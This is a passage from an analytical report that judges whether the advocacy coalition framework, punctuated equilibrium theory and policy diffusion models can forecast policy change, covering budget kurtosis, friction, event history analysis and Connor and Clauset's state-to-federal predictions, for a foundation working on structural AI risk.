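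The articles also only weakly support the idea that external events produce major changes and learning produces minor ones. External events accompanied 18 of the 28 changes that researchers called major (64 per cent), compared with 60 per cent of all changes. Learning accompanied 12 of the 20 minor changes (60 per cent), compared with 56 per cent of all changes. Ten of the major changes had no recorded external event, so the original hypothesis, which held that major change requires one, fails unless researchers overlooked some events.

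The evidence for the proposed mechanism is no stronger. A shock is supposed to change policy by shifting resources or by opening and closing venues, but researchers recorded each of these in only 20 of the 78 policy changes that involved an external event. Many of the studies also didn't establish the order of events, so a shift in resources may have come after the policy changed.

The dominant coalition's beliefs changed in 29 of the 131 cases of policy change and in none of the 17 cases without it. This difference would be convincing evidence of an early signal if someone had surveyed the dominant coalition before the decision. But a researcher who already knows that policy has changed has a reason to look for changed beliefs. The framework also treats policy as a translation of the winning coalition's beliefs, so the measurements of beliefs and policy are not independent.

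The counts also bear on the incumbency hypothesis. Of the 131 changes, fewer than a fifth involved a new dominant coalition, and 20 were imposed by a higher jurisdiction. The hypothesis is consistent with these counts only if most of the remaining changes were minor or researchers missed some transfers of power. Most of the articles don't classify their changes as major or minor, so these figures can't show whether the hypothesis holds.

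The framework's claims about coalitions have done somewhat better. In established subsystems, people tend to work with those who share their beliefs, and *Analyzing Beliefs and Coordination in Nascent Policy Subsystems* (Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2025) describes the support for this as broad. Another hypothesis is that allies and opponents in a major controversy stay fairly stable for a decade or so. That would be useful to a foundation with a three-year grant, but Weible and Nohrstedt report mixed results, with some coalitions holding together and others losing members.

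The results on learning are mixed too. Learning within a coalition usually reinforces what its members already believe. Learning between opponents should be most likely when conflict is moderate, because people ignore a dispute that seems unimportant and defend their positions when the stakes are very high. It should also be easier when good quantitative data exist and when the problem concerns nature rather than society. Structural AI risk is a social problem with little agreed data, so these hypotheses imply that a research report will rarely change opponents' minds. However, researchers have tested the hypothesis about natural and social problems less than most of the others. A study of Danish pharmacy policy also found that learning between opponents had changed even policy core beliefs, which the framework's founders did not expect.

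Newer work looks at many decisions within one subsystem. In *The Antecedents and Evolution of Policy Change*, Fullerton, Heikkila and colleagues analysed 76 changes in Colorado's oil and gas policy between 2007 and 2021, about five a year. They say most earlier studies of policy change describe a single instance and confirm one or more of the four routes. In Colorado they also found other antecedents, including efforts to reduce conflict, commitments left over from earlier issues, and technical learning within the bureaucracy. They do not think this refutes the four routes. But a list that researchers can keep extending is no easier to use in a forecast, and the study cannot show which antecedents matter because it has no comparable cases in which policy did not change.

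### Boundaries, members and "major" change

The framework's central terms leave a lot to the researcher's judgement. Whether a change is major depends partly on where the researcher draws the subsystem's boundary. Weible and Nohrstedt define the policy core as the parts of a policy that span the whole subsystem, and secondary aspects as those that concern only a section of it or technical details. A law against automated hiring would therefore be a secondary change in a subsystem for AI policy in general, but could be a major one in a subsystem for recruitment.

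The boundary also determines whether a shock counts as internal or external. The Santa Barbara spill was internal to petroleum policy, but someone studying Californian fisheries could reasonably call it external. This matters because only an internal shock is supposed to make the dominant coalition doubt its own policy. Sabatier and Weible recommend drawing the boundary around the institutions that structure people's interactions, as researchers did for American car pollution. That works less well for national policy, the subject of about half the applications since 2007, because many national issues overlap.

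Deciding who belongs to a coalition also takes judgement, because members must coordinate, and coordination can range from carrying out a joint plan to watching what allies do and acting accordingly. In a dispute over marine reserves in California, recreational and commercial fishers both opposed the reserves but disagreed about the causes of the problem and coordinated differently. Weible and Sabatier counted them as one divided coalition, though someone else might have counted two. The number of coalitions can also depend on how many beliefs a researcher measures. Measuring two or three core beliefs is usually enough to find two sides, but measuring more may reveal a third.

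Satoh, Gronow and Ylä-Anttila (2023) argue in *The Advocacy Coalition Index* that earlier research defined and measured coalitions inconsistently, and they propose a new method for identifying them. Even a good measure may soon be out of date. *Advocacy Coalition Framework, self-interest and policy change in German munitions policy* (2026), a Policy & Politics summary of research by Pechmann and Hinkel, reports that collaboration came about partly because coalitions dissolved, new actors entered and beliefs converged across groups, and not only because rival coalitions negotiated. Anyone applying the incumbency hypothesis to this case would have had to decide whether the founding coalition still existed.

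Only 19 of the 67 articles that Pierce, Peterson and Hicks reviewed classified any change as major or minor, although Sabatier and Jenkins-Smith considered this distinction one of the framework's strengths. Coding the published cases was not straightforward either. Pierce, in *Policy Change and the Advocacy Coalition Framework*, reports that the coders agreed at least 80 per cent of the time on every item, with a Cohen's kappa above 0.4. Kappa corrects for chance agreement. A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, 1 means perfect agreement, and values just above 0.4 count as moderate. Forecasters would have to make the same judgements about cases that are still unfolding. They could avoid some of the difficulty by writing down the subsystem's boundary, the members of each coalition and the contents of the policy core before the decision.

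### The defenders' reply

Defenders answer that critics are judging a framework as if it were a theory. This is a reasonable defence of the framework's vocabulary, because a foundation might well find it useful to list the coalitions in a subsystem and their resources, even if it learned nothing from the routes hypothesis. The reply does not defend the two hypotheses, which belong to the theory. The founders were also more ambitious than it suggests. Jenkins-Smith and Sabatier wrote in *Evaluating the advocacy coalition framework* that they had developed the framework to provide "a causal theory of the policy process".

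Other critics complain that the framework keeps changing. Sabatier and Weible reply that revising it every six years or so is a strength, and that they want to be "clear enough to be proven wrong". They admit that early versions relied too heavily on American conditions, and in response they added claims about how political systems shape coalitions. Coalitions should be more willing to include others and to compromise where major change requires broad consent, as in Switzerland, than where a parliamentary majority can act alone, as in Britain. This claim could be proven wrong, so it is a real addition to the theory, whereas lengthening a list of necessary conditions mainly protects the hypothesis from cases that don't fit it.

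Negotiated agreements show that a new route to policy change can be testable. Sabatier and Weible list nine conditions for success, including a hurting stalemate, participation by all the main groups, a neutral leader, growing trust and a lack of attractive alternative venues. Researchers could check most of these before an agreement. Sabatier and Weible call a hurting stalemate the basic precondition, but by Knowt's count researchers recorded one in only 12 of the 41 changes that involved negotiation. Either negotiation often succeeds without a stalemate or researchers often fail to look for one.

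Leading users of the framework accept that its theory of change needs work. Weible and Nohrstedt write that it is largely unknown in theory how a coalition will exploit an opportunity, and they suggest studying how events redistribute resources between coalitions. *Assessing the Past and Planning the Future* (Ingold, Nohrstedt and Weible) sets out to update the hypotheses on learning and policy change, with more attention to why policies stay the same. *The Advocacy Coalition Framework* (Jenkins-Smith and Weible, 2025) brings together eleven new case studies and recommends ways to adapt the framework. The most useful revision for a forecaster would specify which shocks help which coalitions and count how often the same kinds of shocks led to no policy change.

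### New issues

The framework is weakest on new issues, which probably include structural AI risk. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues give three signs of a "nascent" subsystem: people have only recently put the issue, or a new view of it, on the agenda; there is little or no policy on it; and nobody is sure which level of government should deal with it. The few studies of such subsystems could not confirm some of the framework's key assumptions. People who are new to an issue have less settled beliefs about it, so it is harder for them to find allies who think alike. They may coordinate because they share an opponent or need each other's resources. The incumbency hypothesis doesn't apply until a coalition has set up a programme.

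The foundation could still use one conditional claim. If an established subsystem absorbs a new issue, its existing coalitions are likely to take up their usual positions on it. If the issue forms a subsystem of its own, researchers expect fragmented beliefs and short-lived "coalitions of convenience". So if competition specialists took over the issue of how much a few AI firms should control, past fights over competition policy would be a fair guide to who would take which side. If no established group took it over, a list of allies made at the start of a three-year grant might be out of date before the grant ended.

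Researchers can draw such a map, but they have to improvise somewhat. Ingold, Wiedemann and colleagues surveyed organisations involved in three new Swiss issues: fracking in the canton of Neuchâtel, food waste, and resistance to antibiotics and similar drugs. Official records were too sparse to show who mattered, so they recommend relying more on reputation. They interviewed experts and asked respondents to name anyone missing from the list. They also had to borrow their lists of likely core beliefs from research on related subjects, such as Swiss energy policy and waste management. In the fracking case, 22 of the 41 organisations replied, compared with 47 of 66 for food waste and 37 of 59 for drug resistance.

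## Can punctuated equilibrium theory say when or where policy will jump?

Punctuated equilibrium theory predicts that yearly policy changes will include a great many tiny ones, a few huge ones and not much in between, but it doesn't predict when the huge ones will happen. Budget data fit this pattern very well, but several other causes could produce the same pattern. Baumgartner and Jones also expect the pattern to be more extreme in institutions where decisions are harder to reach. That claim is closer to what the small foundation needs, because it concerns where large changes happen.

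### How attention produces long pauses and sudden changes

The theory starts from the fact that a national government has thousands of policies, but its leaders can think about only a few at a time. They leave the rest to specialists in agencies, committees and interest groups. A group of specialists has a *policy monopoly* when it controls decisions on a subject and most outsiders accept its view of what the policy is for. *Punctuated-Equilibrium Theory* (True, Jones and Baumgartner, 2006) therefore treats stability as the usual condition of policy and crisis as the exception.

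American pesticide policy is a standard example. Epp and Baumgartner (2014), in *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium in Public Budgets?*, recall that until the mid-1950s people saw pesticides as a marvel that would improve farming and public health, and large parts of the country were sprayed with DDT. As long as outsiders shared that view, anyone who complained about the damage had to complain to people who believed in the programme. This is *negative feedback*, in which pressure for change sets off a reaction that cancels it. Markets work similarly when a higher price draws in more goods, which brings the price back down.

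In *positive feedback*, one change makes the next more likely. A critical newspaper story leads to a hearing, which gives other newspapers something to report, and politicians who had ignored the subject take it up because their rivals have. Jones and Baumgartner's draft chapter *Policy Punctuations* calls these chain reactions cascades, in which people respond more to one another than to the problem. A change of venue can speed up a cascade. Opponents of pesticides who failed to persuade an agriculture committee could try a court or an environmental agency, where the farm lobby had fewer allies.

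The average share of a year's press articles on pesticides that were favourable fell from 93 per cent before 1957 to 29 per cent afterwards. Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, which many people remember as the turning point, came out in 1962, five years after the coverage changed.

Institutions add friction, the cost of reaching a decision. An American bill, for example, needs a majority in both houses of Congress and normally the president's signature. Jones and Baumgartner (2005), in *A Model of Choice for Public Policy*, write the response of an ideal institution with no such costs as R = βS, where S is the strength of the signal that something needs attention and β is the benefit of acting on it. With a fixed cost C, the response becomes R = βS − C, and the institution does not respond until βS exceeds C. They consider a fixed cost unrealistic. Opponents may not bother to block a small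 change but will mobilise against a large one, and supporters may join a bandwagon once a large change looks possible. So they expect the cost to depend on the signal, though they do not know exactly how.

Friction matters most when problems pile up. Suppose the need for spending on a programme grows by $1 million a year. A government without friction would add $1 million every year, but one that can act only when the gap reaches $10 million would add nothing for nine years and then $10 million in the tenth.

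Something like this happened to Social Security, the American federal pension system. *Policy Punctuations* describes a window of opportunity that lasted through the 1940s. Presidents Roosevelt and Truman wanted reform, advisory commissions recommended it, and an expansion would have brought in revenue the government badly needed during the war. Members of Congress introduced 54 Social Security bills in 1941 and 17 in 1943. Yet Congress made only two very minor changes before 1950, when it raised benefits by 77 per cent and greatly extended coverage. Spending rose by 25 per cent in the next fiscal year and by 37 per cent the year after.

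Friction plausibly explains why the reform took so long and was so large. But someone in 1943 who saw both the pressure and the obstacles might still not have known whether to expect reform in 1944, in 1960 or never.

### Why small adjustments should produce a normal curve

The older view, called incrementalism, was that officials start from last year's policy and adjust it slightly. As an equation, this is

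P(t) = P(t−1) + e(t),

where P(t) is this year's budget, P(t−1) is last year's and e(t) is the adjustment. Many small influences make up the adjustment, such as a lobbying campaign, a rise in the number of claimants or a minister's preferences. Some push the budget up and others push it down.

If the influences are independent and none of them dominates, their sum will roughly follow a normal (bell-shaped) curve, even if the separate influences do not. This is the central limit theorem, and it explains why 100 coin tosses usually give close to 50 heads and almost never 80. The yearly change, P(t) − P(t−1), equals e(t), so under incrementalism the changes should follow a normal curve too.

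Jones and Baumgartner illustrated this with a simulation. They took five variables with oddly shaped distributions, gave them equal weight and added them up 10,000 times. The sums had a kurtosis of 2.94, close to the 3 of a normal curve. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean, divided by the square of the variance. When they gave one variable 80 per cent of the weight and the other four 5 per cent each, the kurtosis rose to 5.65. In their interpretation, the uneven weighting reflects how people with limited attention decide, fixing on one indicator, neglecting the others, and catching up abruptly when they can no longer ignore them.

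Most budgets also grow. If a budget grows by a constant share k each year, apart from random influences, then

P(t) = (1 + k)P(t−1) + e(t).

Subtracting P(t−1) from both sides leaves a change of kP(t−1) + e(t), and dividing by P(t−1) gives the proportional change:

[P(t) − P(t−1)] / P(t−1) = k + e(t)/P(t−1).

The draft chapter multiplies k by e(t) on the right-hand side, which does not follow and would make the average growth rate zero. The published article has the correct version. The typical American programme has grown by about 4 per cent a year since 1947, so k is about 0.04. Under incrementalism, the percentage changes should form a normal curve centred on 4 per cent.

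That conclusion also assumes that random influences are proportionally as large in big programmes as in small ones. The last term is e(t) divided by the budget, so if random influences are the same size in dollars in every programme, small programmes will have much larger percentage changes, and the changes across programmes will not follow a single normal curve.

### What budgets look like

Jones and Baumgartner combined the yearly percentage changes, adjusted for inflation, in all the categories of the American federal budget from 1947 to 2003. Compared with a normal curve, the distribution had a taller peak around small changes, fewer moderate changes and many more extreme ones. Other researchers found this shape, called leptokurtic or fat-tailed, in the budgets of American cities, Texas school districts, Danish local authorities and the British and German governments.

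Epp and Baumgartner extended the American series to 2012, which gave them 3,831 yearly changes in 66 categories. A few enormous values can dominate ordinary kurtosis, so they also used L-kurtosis, which is less sensitive to them. L-kurtosis is about 0.12 for a normal curve and cannot exceed 1, and for the federal budget it was 0.62. This is strong evidence that incrementalism is not a complete account of budgeting, although it describes most years well enough.

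The theory therefore makes a successful scientific prediction in Dowding and Miller's sense, but only about thousands of decisions at once. In *Policy Punctuations*, Jones and Baumgartner call forecasting particular events and governments' reactions "probably a fool's errand", at least until the policy sciences are further advanced. The chapter compares policy to earthquakes. Seismologists cannot say when the next large one will come, but they know roughly how many small earthquakes occur for each large one.

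Seismologists also know where the faults are, so builders can learn which cities are riskier. The policy equivalent would be a list of the institutions where large changes are most likely. To make that list, researchers need to know what causes the fat tails.

### Fat tails without friction

Suppose a government has ten programmes, nine with budgets of $250 million and one with a budget of $50 million. Every year, many small influences change each budget by a random amount that follows a normal curve with a standard deviation of $5 million. That is 2 per cent of the larger budgets and 10 per cent of the small one. Leaving growth aside, this is exactly the incrementalism that the first equation describes.

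If a researcher pools all the percentage changes, 90 per cent of them come from a normal curve with a standard deviation of 2 per cent and 10 per cent from one with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The variance of the mixture is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 100 = 13.6. For a normal curve centred on zero, the average fourth power is three times the square of the variance, so the mixture's is 3 × (0.9 × 16 + 0.1 × 10,000), or about 3,043. Dividing by 13.6 squared gives a kurtosis of about 16.

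| Size of yearly change, up or down | Mixture | One normal curve with the same variance |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2% | 63% | 41% |
| 4% to 8% | 7% | 25% |
| Over 15% | 1.3% | 0.005% |

The mixture has the tall peak, the shortage of moderate changes and the fat tails. Changes of more than 15 per cent are over 250 times as common as under the single curve. Yet the example involves no neglected problems, no institutions resisting change and no cascades.

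Jones and Baumgartner wrote that when we observe such a distribution, "we can conclude that disproportionate information processing is occurring". The example shows that this does not follow. Their simulation does not establish it either, because they concede that they have no theorem behind it and that relying on one indicator would produce a normal curve if that indicator were normally distributed.

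Bruce Desmarais raised a related objection in *Punctuated equilibrium or incrementalism in policymaking* (2019). Fat tails can distinguish punctuated equilibrium from incrementalism only if the variance of the inputs to policy stays constant over time. Desmarais found that the variance changes in public opinion surveys, according to PoliSciData's summary of the article, *Heavy-Tailed Policy Changes*. A government that responded smoothly to both calm and turbulent years would therefore also produce fat tails.

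Baumgartner accepts part of this. In *Explaining Punctuations*, Baumgartner and Epp (2013) compare the number of Americans over 55, which changes slowly and drives Social Security spending, with hurricane damage, which varies wildly and drives disaster relief. They conclude that even a government with no friction would make sudden changes in spending if it responded to unstable inputs.

Limited money may have a similar effect. In *A Really Simple Explanation of Policy Punctuations?* (2012), Prange and Serritzlew simulated agencies that compete for funds and close if they run out. All the random inputs were normally distributed, and the model contained no friction. Funding changes had an average L-kurtosis of 0.20 in small parts of the system, but were nearly normally distributed across the whole system.

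None of this rules out friction. Prange and Serritzlew's tails are much thinner than those of real budgets, and they think friction and attention are needed to explain the difference. The ten-programme example also has thinner tails than real budgets, with an L-kurtosis of about 0.3, although a wider range of standard deviations would raise it. Mixing different categories can't be the whole explanation, because some categories have fat tails by themselves. Baumgartner and Epp cite an L-kurtosis of 0.2 for interest on the American national debt and 0.6 for Medicare, the health programme for older people. Volatility that changes over time could still explain some of the fatness within categories. Fat tails count against a steady incremental process, but friction is only one of several causes that fit them.

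### Jumps that reverse and changes that build up

The yearly distribution also doesn't show whether jumps last. Epp and Baumgartner ranked all the yearly changes from the deepest cut to the largest increase, counted the top and bottom tenths as jumps, and checked how long they lasted. Of the 726 jumps they could follow for four years, 279 (38 per cent) had lost at least half of the change by then. With looser and stricter definitions, the share of temporary jumps ranged from 17 to 54 per cent.

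Disaster relief had the most jumps in spending. Its budget rises sharply after a hurricane and then falls again, so one year's spending only weakly predicts the next year's (the correlation is 0.20). Spending on space flight rose steeply for the Apollo missions and later fell, but never returned to its earlier level. The theory was meant to explain changes like the one for Apollo, in which a new view of a subject takes hold.

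To test whether temporary jumps create the fat tails, Epp and Baumgartner removed the nine categories with the most such jumps. L-kurtosis fell only from 0.62 to 0.56, so the shape does not depend on disaster relief and a few similar budgets. But the remaining categories still differ in volatility, so the test does not answer the objection about mixtures.

Other critics argue that yearly data miss slow changes that add up. Benjamin Cashore and Michael Howlett described how forest policy in the Pacific Northwest changed fundamentally through a series of small steps to protect endangered species. Segal and Baumgartner (2024) took up this criticism in *How budgets change*. They divided each category of the federal budget from 1947 to 2014 into runs of years in which it kept growing or shrinking, ignoring one-year reversals that the next year cancelled. About 65 per cent of yearly changes belonged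 to runs of four years or more.

Segal and Baumgartner reasoned that if these long trends were smooth responses to growing problems, the changes within them should have thinner tails than the changes outside them. The tails were about equally fat, with an L-kurtosis of 0.58 within long trends and 0.57 outside them. Measured from beginning to end, the long trends had an L-kurtosis of about 0.71. Segal and Baumgartner take these results as support for punctuated equilibrium theory, although a mixture of calm and volatile programmes could have produced the same figures.

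They also found, more usefully, that six of the 202 long upward trends (3 per cent) accounted for half of all the growth. Spending on housing assistance rose from $326 million in 1954 to $147 billion in 1975, in 2009 dollars, and most of the increase came in the last two years. Medicare grew from about $5 billion in 1966 to $487 billion in 2014, mostly at a steady pace after a very large first increase. The largest changes in the budget combined sudden jumps with years of growth in the same direction.

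American drug regulation developed in a similar way. Segal and Baumgartner cite Daniel Carpenter's history of the Food and Drug Administration. The agency gained major powers in 1938, after a poisonous medicine killed patients, and again in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster. In between, it slowly built up its staff and the scientific case for stricter rules. If the foundation had been interested in drug safety in 1955, a theory that implied waiting for the next jump would have misled it.

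### Are there signs that a jump is coming?

Knowing only that there is a new administration doesn't seem to help a forecaster predict jumps in budgets. Baumgartner and Epp used a stricter definition, under which a tenth of all changes count as jumps. They found that jumps made up 10.1 per cent of the changes in presidents' first budgets and 10.0 per cent in later ones, and were not noticeably more common at any other point in a presidency. In the lobbying study discussed earlier, however, what the administration wanted on a particular issue mattered a great deal.

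Attention predicts jumps slightly better. Between 1996 and 2006, with a fifth of all changes now counted as jumps, jumps occurred in 23 per cent of cases where the subject was often on the front page of the *New York Times* and in 19 per cent of the others. Only 26 cases had heavy coverage, so this amounts to six jumps instead of the expected five.

The clearest signal was a sharp change in public opinion on the subject. In the next budget after such a change, 34 per cent of spending decisions were jumps, compared with 17 per cent otherwise. Most opinion shifts were still not followed by a jump, so using the signal would improve the Brier score only from about 0.164 to 0.159, even on the data that Baumgartner and Epp used to find it. The figures also combine increases with cuts, so an advocate could not use the signal to tell which was more likely.

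A budget that has just jumped is more likely to jump again, according to a study by Robinson and colleagues (2014) that Segal and Baumgartner describe. Flink and Robinson (2020) studied more than 1,000 Texas school districts and found that a significant number of jumps were immediately reversed. This suggests that advocates who have just won a large increase should keep some money back to defend it.

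### What would refute an account of one jump?

Punctuated equilibrium theory can nearly always explain a policy's history afterwards, but its explanations fit both change and no change, so they give no reason to expect one over the other. If attention rose and policy changed, attention overcame the friction, and if policy stayed the same, the friction was too strong. *Policy Punctuations* allows for cascades that fade away like fads, and in the Social Security case a window of opportunity stayed open for years without result.

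The name has attracted criticism too. Baumgartner and Jones took it from the palaeontologists Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould, who argued in 1972 that species stay much the same for long periods and that new ones appear relatively quickly. David Prindle examined this borrowing in *Importing Concepts from Biology into Political Science* (2012). The fossil record can't support a claim about legislatures, which have no equivalent of a new species. But the theory's account of attention and friction doesn't depend on the biology, so a poor metaphor would not make the theory wrong.

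A more serious question is what researchers are measuring. *The Comparative Policy Agendas Project* (Dowding, Hindmoor and Martin, 2015) reviews the large dataset behind much of this work, which sorts policy agendas by subject, and examines how well its users explain what they find. A count of hearings on pesticides, for instance, rises whether members want stricter rules or looser ones. Jones replied that the project is a measurement system, which people can use without accepting punctuated equilibrium theory, and Dowding and colleagues published a rejoinder. Jones's reply defends the data, but it leaves open whether a rise in attention explains a particular change in policy.

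Johanna Kuhlmann and Jeroen van der Heijden (2018) reviewed applications of the theory and criticised researchers for using it selectively. They also note that Baumgartner and Jones identify punctuations from a whole distribution of changes. A researcher who calls a single reform a punctuation because it looks large has not used that method.

An account of a single jump can still be tested. Suppose someone claims that newspapers turned against pesticides, that critics then found a new venue, and that this venue changed the policy. The account fails if the policy changed before the coverage did, if the old committee made the decision, or if the change was gone within a few years. It is weaker if equally bad coverage of similar products usually led to no policy change.

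The theory does fail some checks like these. Peter John and Shaun Bevan examined large changes in the subjects of British legislation from 1911 to 2008. By Epp and Baumgartner's account, about half of these changes were procedural or drew almost no public attention, so a surge of attention cannot explain them. Michael Givel (2006) found the opposite failure in American state tobacco policy, which did not follow a punctuated pattern between 1990 and 2003 although health campaigners had mobilised strongly for change.

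A forecaster would have to make the claim before the outcome was known, for example that a bill's chances of passing double once a second committee holds hearings on it. Bills that failed after those hearings would then count against the claim instead of as examples of friction.

### Does friction show which venues are jumpy?

The theory's claim about friction offers its best chance of predicting where policy will jump. *Policy Punctuations* states in advance that if researchers rank institutions by how hard it is to reach a decision in them, kurtosis should rise with the difficulty. Holding a hearing is easier than passing a law, so the number of laws on each subject should change more abruptly from year to year than the number of hearings.

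*Punctuated Equilibrium in Comparative Perspective* (Baumgartner, Breunig and colleagues, 2009) found that friction was greater at later stages of policymaking in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. This is a success for the theory, because the order of the stages was fixed beforehand and the prediction could have been wrong. But the study compares hearings with laws, and the foundation wants to compare one legislature with another, or a legislature with a regulator.

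High kurtosis means that the extreme changes are very large compared with the usual ones, not that large changes are frequent. Medicare had the highest L-kurtosis of the federal budget categories in the comparison that Baumgartner and Epp cite, but it accounted for only one of the 360 jumps in their own data. PoliSciData's *Gini Coefficient Offers Clearer Measure of Punctuated Policy Change* summarises a proposal to replace kurtosis with the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality. That might make the pattern of changes easier to interpret, but like kurtosis, the Gini coefficient wouldn't measure how likely a change is.

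Counting jumps directly shows more clearly where they happen. Six categories, including disaster relief, farm support and community development, accounted for a third of the 360 jumps, while 14 categories had none in more than sixty years. A forecaster could use these counts as base rates. But much of the difference between categories seems to come from unstable inputs, such as hurricanes and crop prices, rather than from the institutions, which are largely the same for every category.

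Epp and Baumgartner tried to predict jumps from features of the budget and of politics, but they could explain very little of the variation (a pseudo-R² of 0.04, where 0 means that the model adds nothing). Each additional agency involved in a category raised the odds of a jump by 4 per cent. They estimated that the odds were about two-thirds lower when the House of Representatives was most polarised than when it was least polarised. Extra agencies and polarisation are both kinds of friction, because they make agreement harder, yet they had opposite effects. The theory can accommodate either result, because friction is supposed to make pauses longer and the eventual jump bigger. Nobody can use friction to forecast how often a venue will act without knowing which effect will be stronger.

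Baumgartner and Epp also compared the 50 American states, a comparison close to the one the foundation has to make. They tried to explain why some states' spending has fatter tails than others', using the strictness of each state's balanced-budget rules, whether voters can pass laws by ballot initiative, and how professional the legislature is. None of these was statistically significant. The only significant predictor was how abruptly the state's tax revenue changed, and the whole model explained about a tenth of the variation. With only 50 cases, the analysis could easily have missed a moderate effect of institutions, but it doesn't support choosing a state on the grounds that its rules make policy more likely to jump.

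Even with a reliable ranking of how prone each venue's policy is to jump, a foundation could not choose a venue from the ranking alone. Christian Breunig and Chris Koski found in 2012 that the more punctuated areas of state budgets grew less over the long term. A foundation that wants one sweeping law might accept a venue that does nothing for years, but a foundation that wants protections to build up over a decade might do better in a venue that makes small changes often.

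## Can diffusion models forecast which laws will spread?

Once several American states have adopted a law, diffusion models can give some idea of which states are likely to follow. They are much worse at predicting which laws will spread widely or become national policy. The small foundation needs both forecasts if it backs a bill in one state and hopes others will copy it.

### How one government influences another

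Political scientists usually distinguish four mechanisms of diffusion: learning, competition, imitation and coercion (Matthews and Boehmke 2026, *Researchers in the Laboratories of Democracy*). Suppose a city has banned smoking in restaurants. A neighbouring city learns if it studies what the ban did to health and to restaurants' takings before it decides. It competes if it keeps smoking legal to draw customers across the boundary. It imitates if it copies the ban because it wants to resemble the first city, whatever the results were. It is coerced if, for example, the state threatens to withhold money from cities without a ban.

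These mechanisms lead to different expectations. If cities learn from one another, a smoking ban that ruined restaurants should discourage other cities from passing one, whereas imitation could spread even a bad law. Matthews and Boehmke cite a study by Craig Volden that found states abandon laws that failed elsewhere, especially in ideologically similar states. Competition can discourage a law, as it does the smoking ban in this example, or encourage one, since a state whose residents buy lottery tickets next door has a reason to start its own lottery.

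Adoption dates rarely show which mechanism spread a law, or whether any did. DellaVigna and Kim point out in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States* (2025) that two neighbouring states may adopt the same policy because one lobbyist works in both. Learning, competition and shared circumstances would all lead nearby states to adopt similar laws, so finding such a cluster does little to show which explanation is right. Many studies don't try to distinguish them. Matthews and Boehmke reviewed 79 articles on diffusion and related subjects from one journal, and 30 included no measure of influence between governments.

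Adoption dates can also hide influence that did occur. Jordan (2019), in *What Happens in Your State Doesn't Stay in Your State*, describes how Richard Lee, a cannabis entrepreneur, paid for the campaign behind a 2010 California ballot measure to legalise recreational use. The measure lost by 53.5 to 46.5 per cent. Two years later, campaigners put similar measures to voters in Colorado, Oregon and Washington, and one of the Colorado organisers had discussed strategy with Lee. Colorado and Washington voted yes. A list of adoption dates therefore shows those two states as pioneers and California, which legalised in 2016, as a follower.

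A forecaster can use a pattern without knowing its cause, as long as the cause keeps operating. The foundation also needs to know the cause. If two states pass the same law only because they face the same problem, a successful campaign in one won't influence the other.

### The chance of adopting this year

The standard method is event history analysis, which Berry and Berry introduced to the field in 1990 with their study of state lotteries. Researchers make a table with one row for each state in each year, starting in the year when the first state adopts the policy. They enter 1 if the state adopts that year and 0 if it doesn't. A state leaves the table after adopting, and the states that remain are the *risk set*. The model estimates the *hazard*, which is the chance that a state adopts this year given that it has not yet done so. A simple version is

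log[h / (1 − h)] = a + bN + cX,

where h is the hazard, N is the share of neighbouring states that have adopted, and X is some feature of the state itself, such as its wealth. The constant a sets the general level, and b and c measure how much the neighbours and the state's own features matter.

If a state has an annual hazard of 5 per cent, its chance of adopting within three years is 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 per cent. If adoption by its neighbours doubles the odds, the hazard rises to 9.5 per cent and the three-year chance to 26 per cent. The foundation could use figures like these to rank states, even if the probabilities themselves were somewhat wrong.

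Berry and Berry found that states were more likely to start a lottery when their neighbours had one, when their public finances were poor, and at certain points in the electoral cycle. Their method combined influences from outside a state with conditions inside it, which earlier researchers had mostly studied separately. But their data begin with the first adoption, so the model can't forecast whether any state will go first.

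### The S-shaped curve

Event history models follow each state separately. The logistic curve describes the total number of adopters, which often grows slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as few states remain. As an equation,

P(t) = K P₀ e^(rt) / [K + P₀(e^(rt) − 1)],

where P(t) is the share of states with the policy after t years, P₀ is the share at the start, r is the growth rate and K is the ceiling. If one state starts, the ceiling is all 50 and r is 0.4, ten states will have the policy after about six years, 25 after ten years and 40 after thirteen.

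*Predicting the outcomes of policy diffusion from U.S. states to federal law* (Connor and Clauset, 2018) used this curve in the most direct attempt so far to turn diffusion research into forecasts. Connor and Clauset collected 170 policies that began in the states, some in the early nineteenth century. Of these, 81 (48 per cent) later became national through an act of Congress, a federal court ruling or a presidential order. They tried to predict which policies would become national, how many states would adopt each one beforehand, and when national action would come.

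### Which state laws become national?

Connor and Clauset tried to predict which policies would become national using 40 yes-or-no traits, most of which earlier researchers had thought important. The traits covered the policy's subject and era, and whether the states that started it were rich, urban, populous, strongly liberal or conservative, or known as innovators. They fitted a statistical model to three-quarters of the policies, tested it on the rest, and rotated the groups until the model had predicted every policy. They repeated this 1,000 times with different groups.

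On average, the model predicted 57.3 per cent of the policies correctly. Always guessing "no" would have been right for 52.3 per cent, so using the 40 traits added about eight correct answers out of 170. A more flexible model did no better (56.9 per cent), and one that used only the five most informative traits scored 51.8 per cent.

Even the small gain may owe a lot to a few events. Health was one of the most informative subjects, and nine of the 14 health policies that began after 1980 became national. But Congress adopted five of those nine in the Affordable Care Act of 2010 and the other four in a 1996 health insurance law, so they are much weaker evidence than nine separate decisions would be.

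The number of states that adopted a policy before national action was no easier to predict. The numbers were spread almost evenly between 1 and 50, which undercuts an old rule of thumb that Washington acts once about half the states have, even though the average was 24.8. None of Connor and Clauset's models beat guessing the average for every policy. If the spread were perfectly even, that guess would be off by about 12 states on average.

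Connor and Clauset suggest that researchers should assume each policy's fate depends on its own circumstances unless someone shows that a general trait predicts it. That is a sensible default for the traits they tested. However, they had no measure of public support or of the president's position, and the president's position was the strongest predictor in Baumgartner and colleagues' lobbying study. Connor and Clauset's result counts against forecasts based on where a law started and what it is about, but a model with better political information might still predict well.

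### Forecasting the year of national action

To predict the timing, Connor and Clauset fitted a logistic curve to the dates when the first few states adopted a policy. They picked a count of adopting states at random from the 81 historical cases and noted the year in which the curve would reach that count. They repeated this 1,000 times, varying the adoption dates slightly, to get a probability for each year.

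They tested the method on same-sex marriage, which the Supreme Court legalised nationally in 2015, and on controls on the ingredients of methamphetamine, which Congress passed in 2006.

| Law and data used | Probability within two years of the true date | Probability ten or more years late |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, first 5 states | 39% | 18% |
| Same-sex marriage, first 10 states | 44% | 18% |
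| Methamphetamine controls, first 5 states | 39% | 18% |
| Methamphetamine controls, first 10 states | 26% | 32% |

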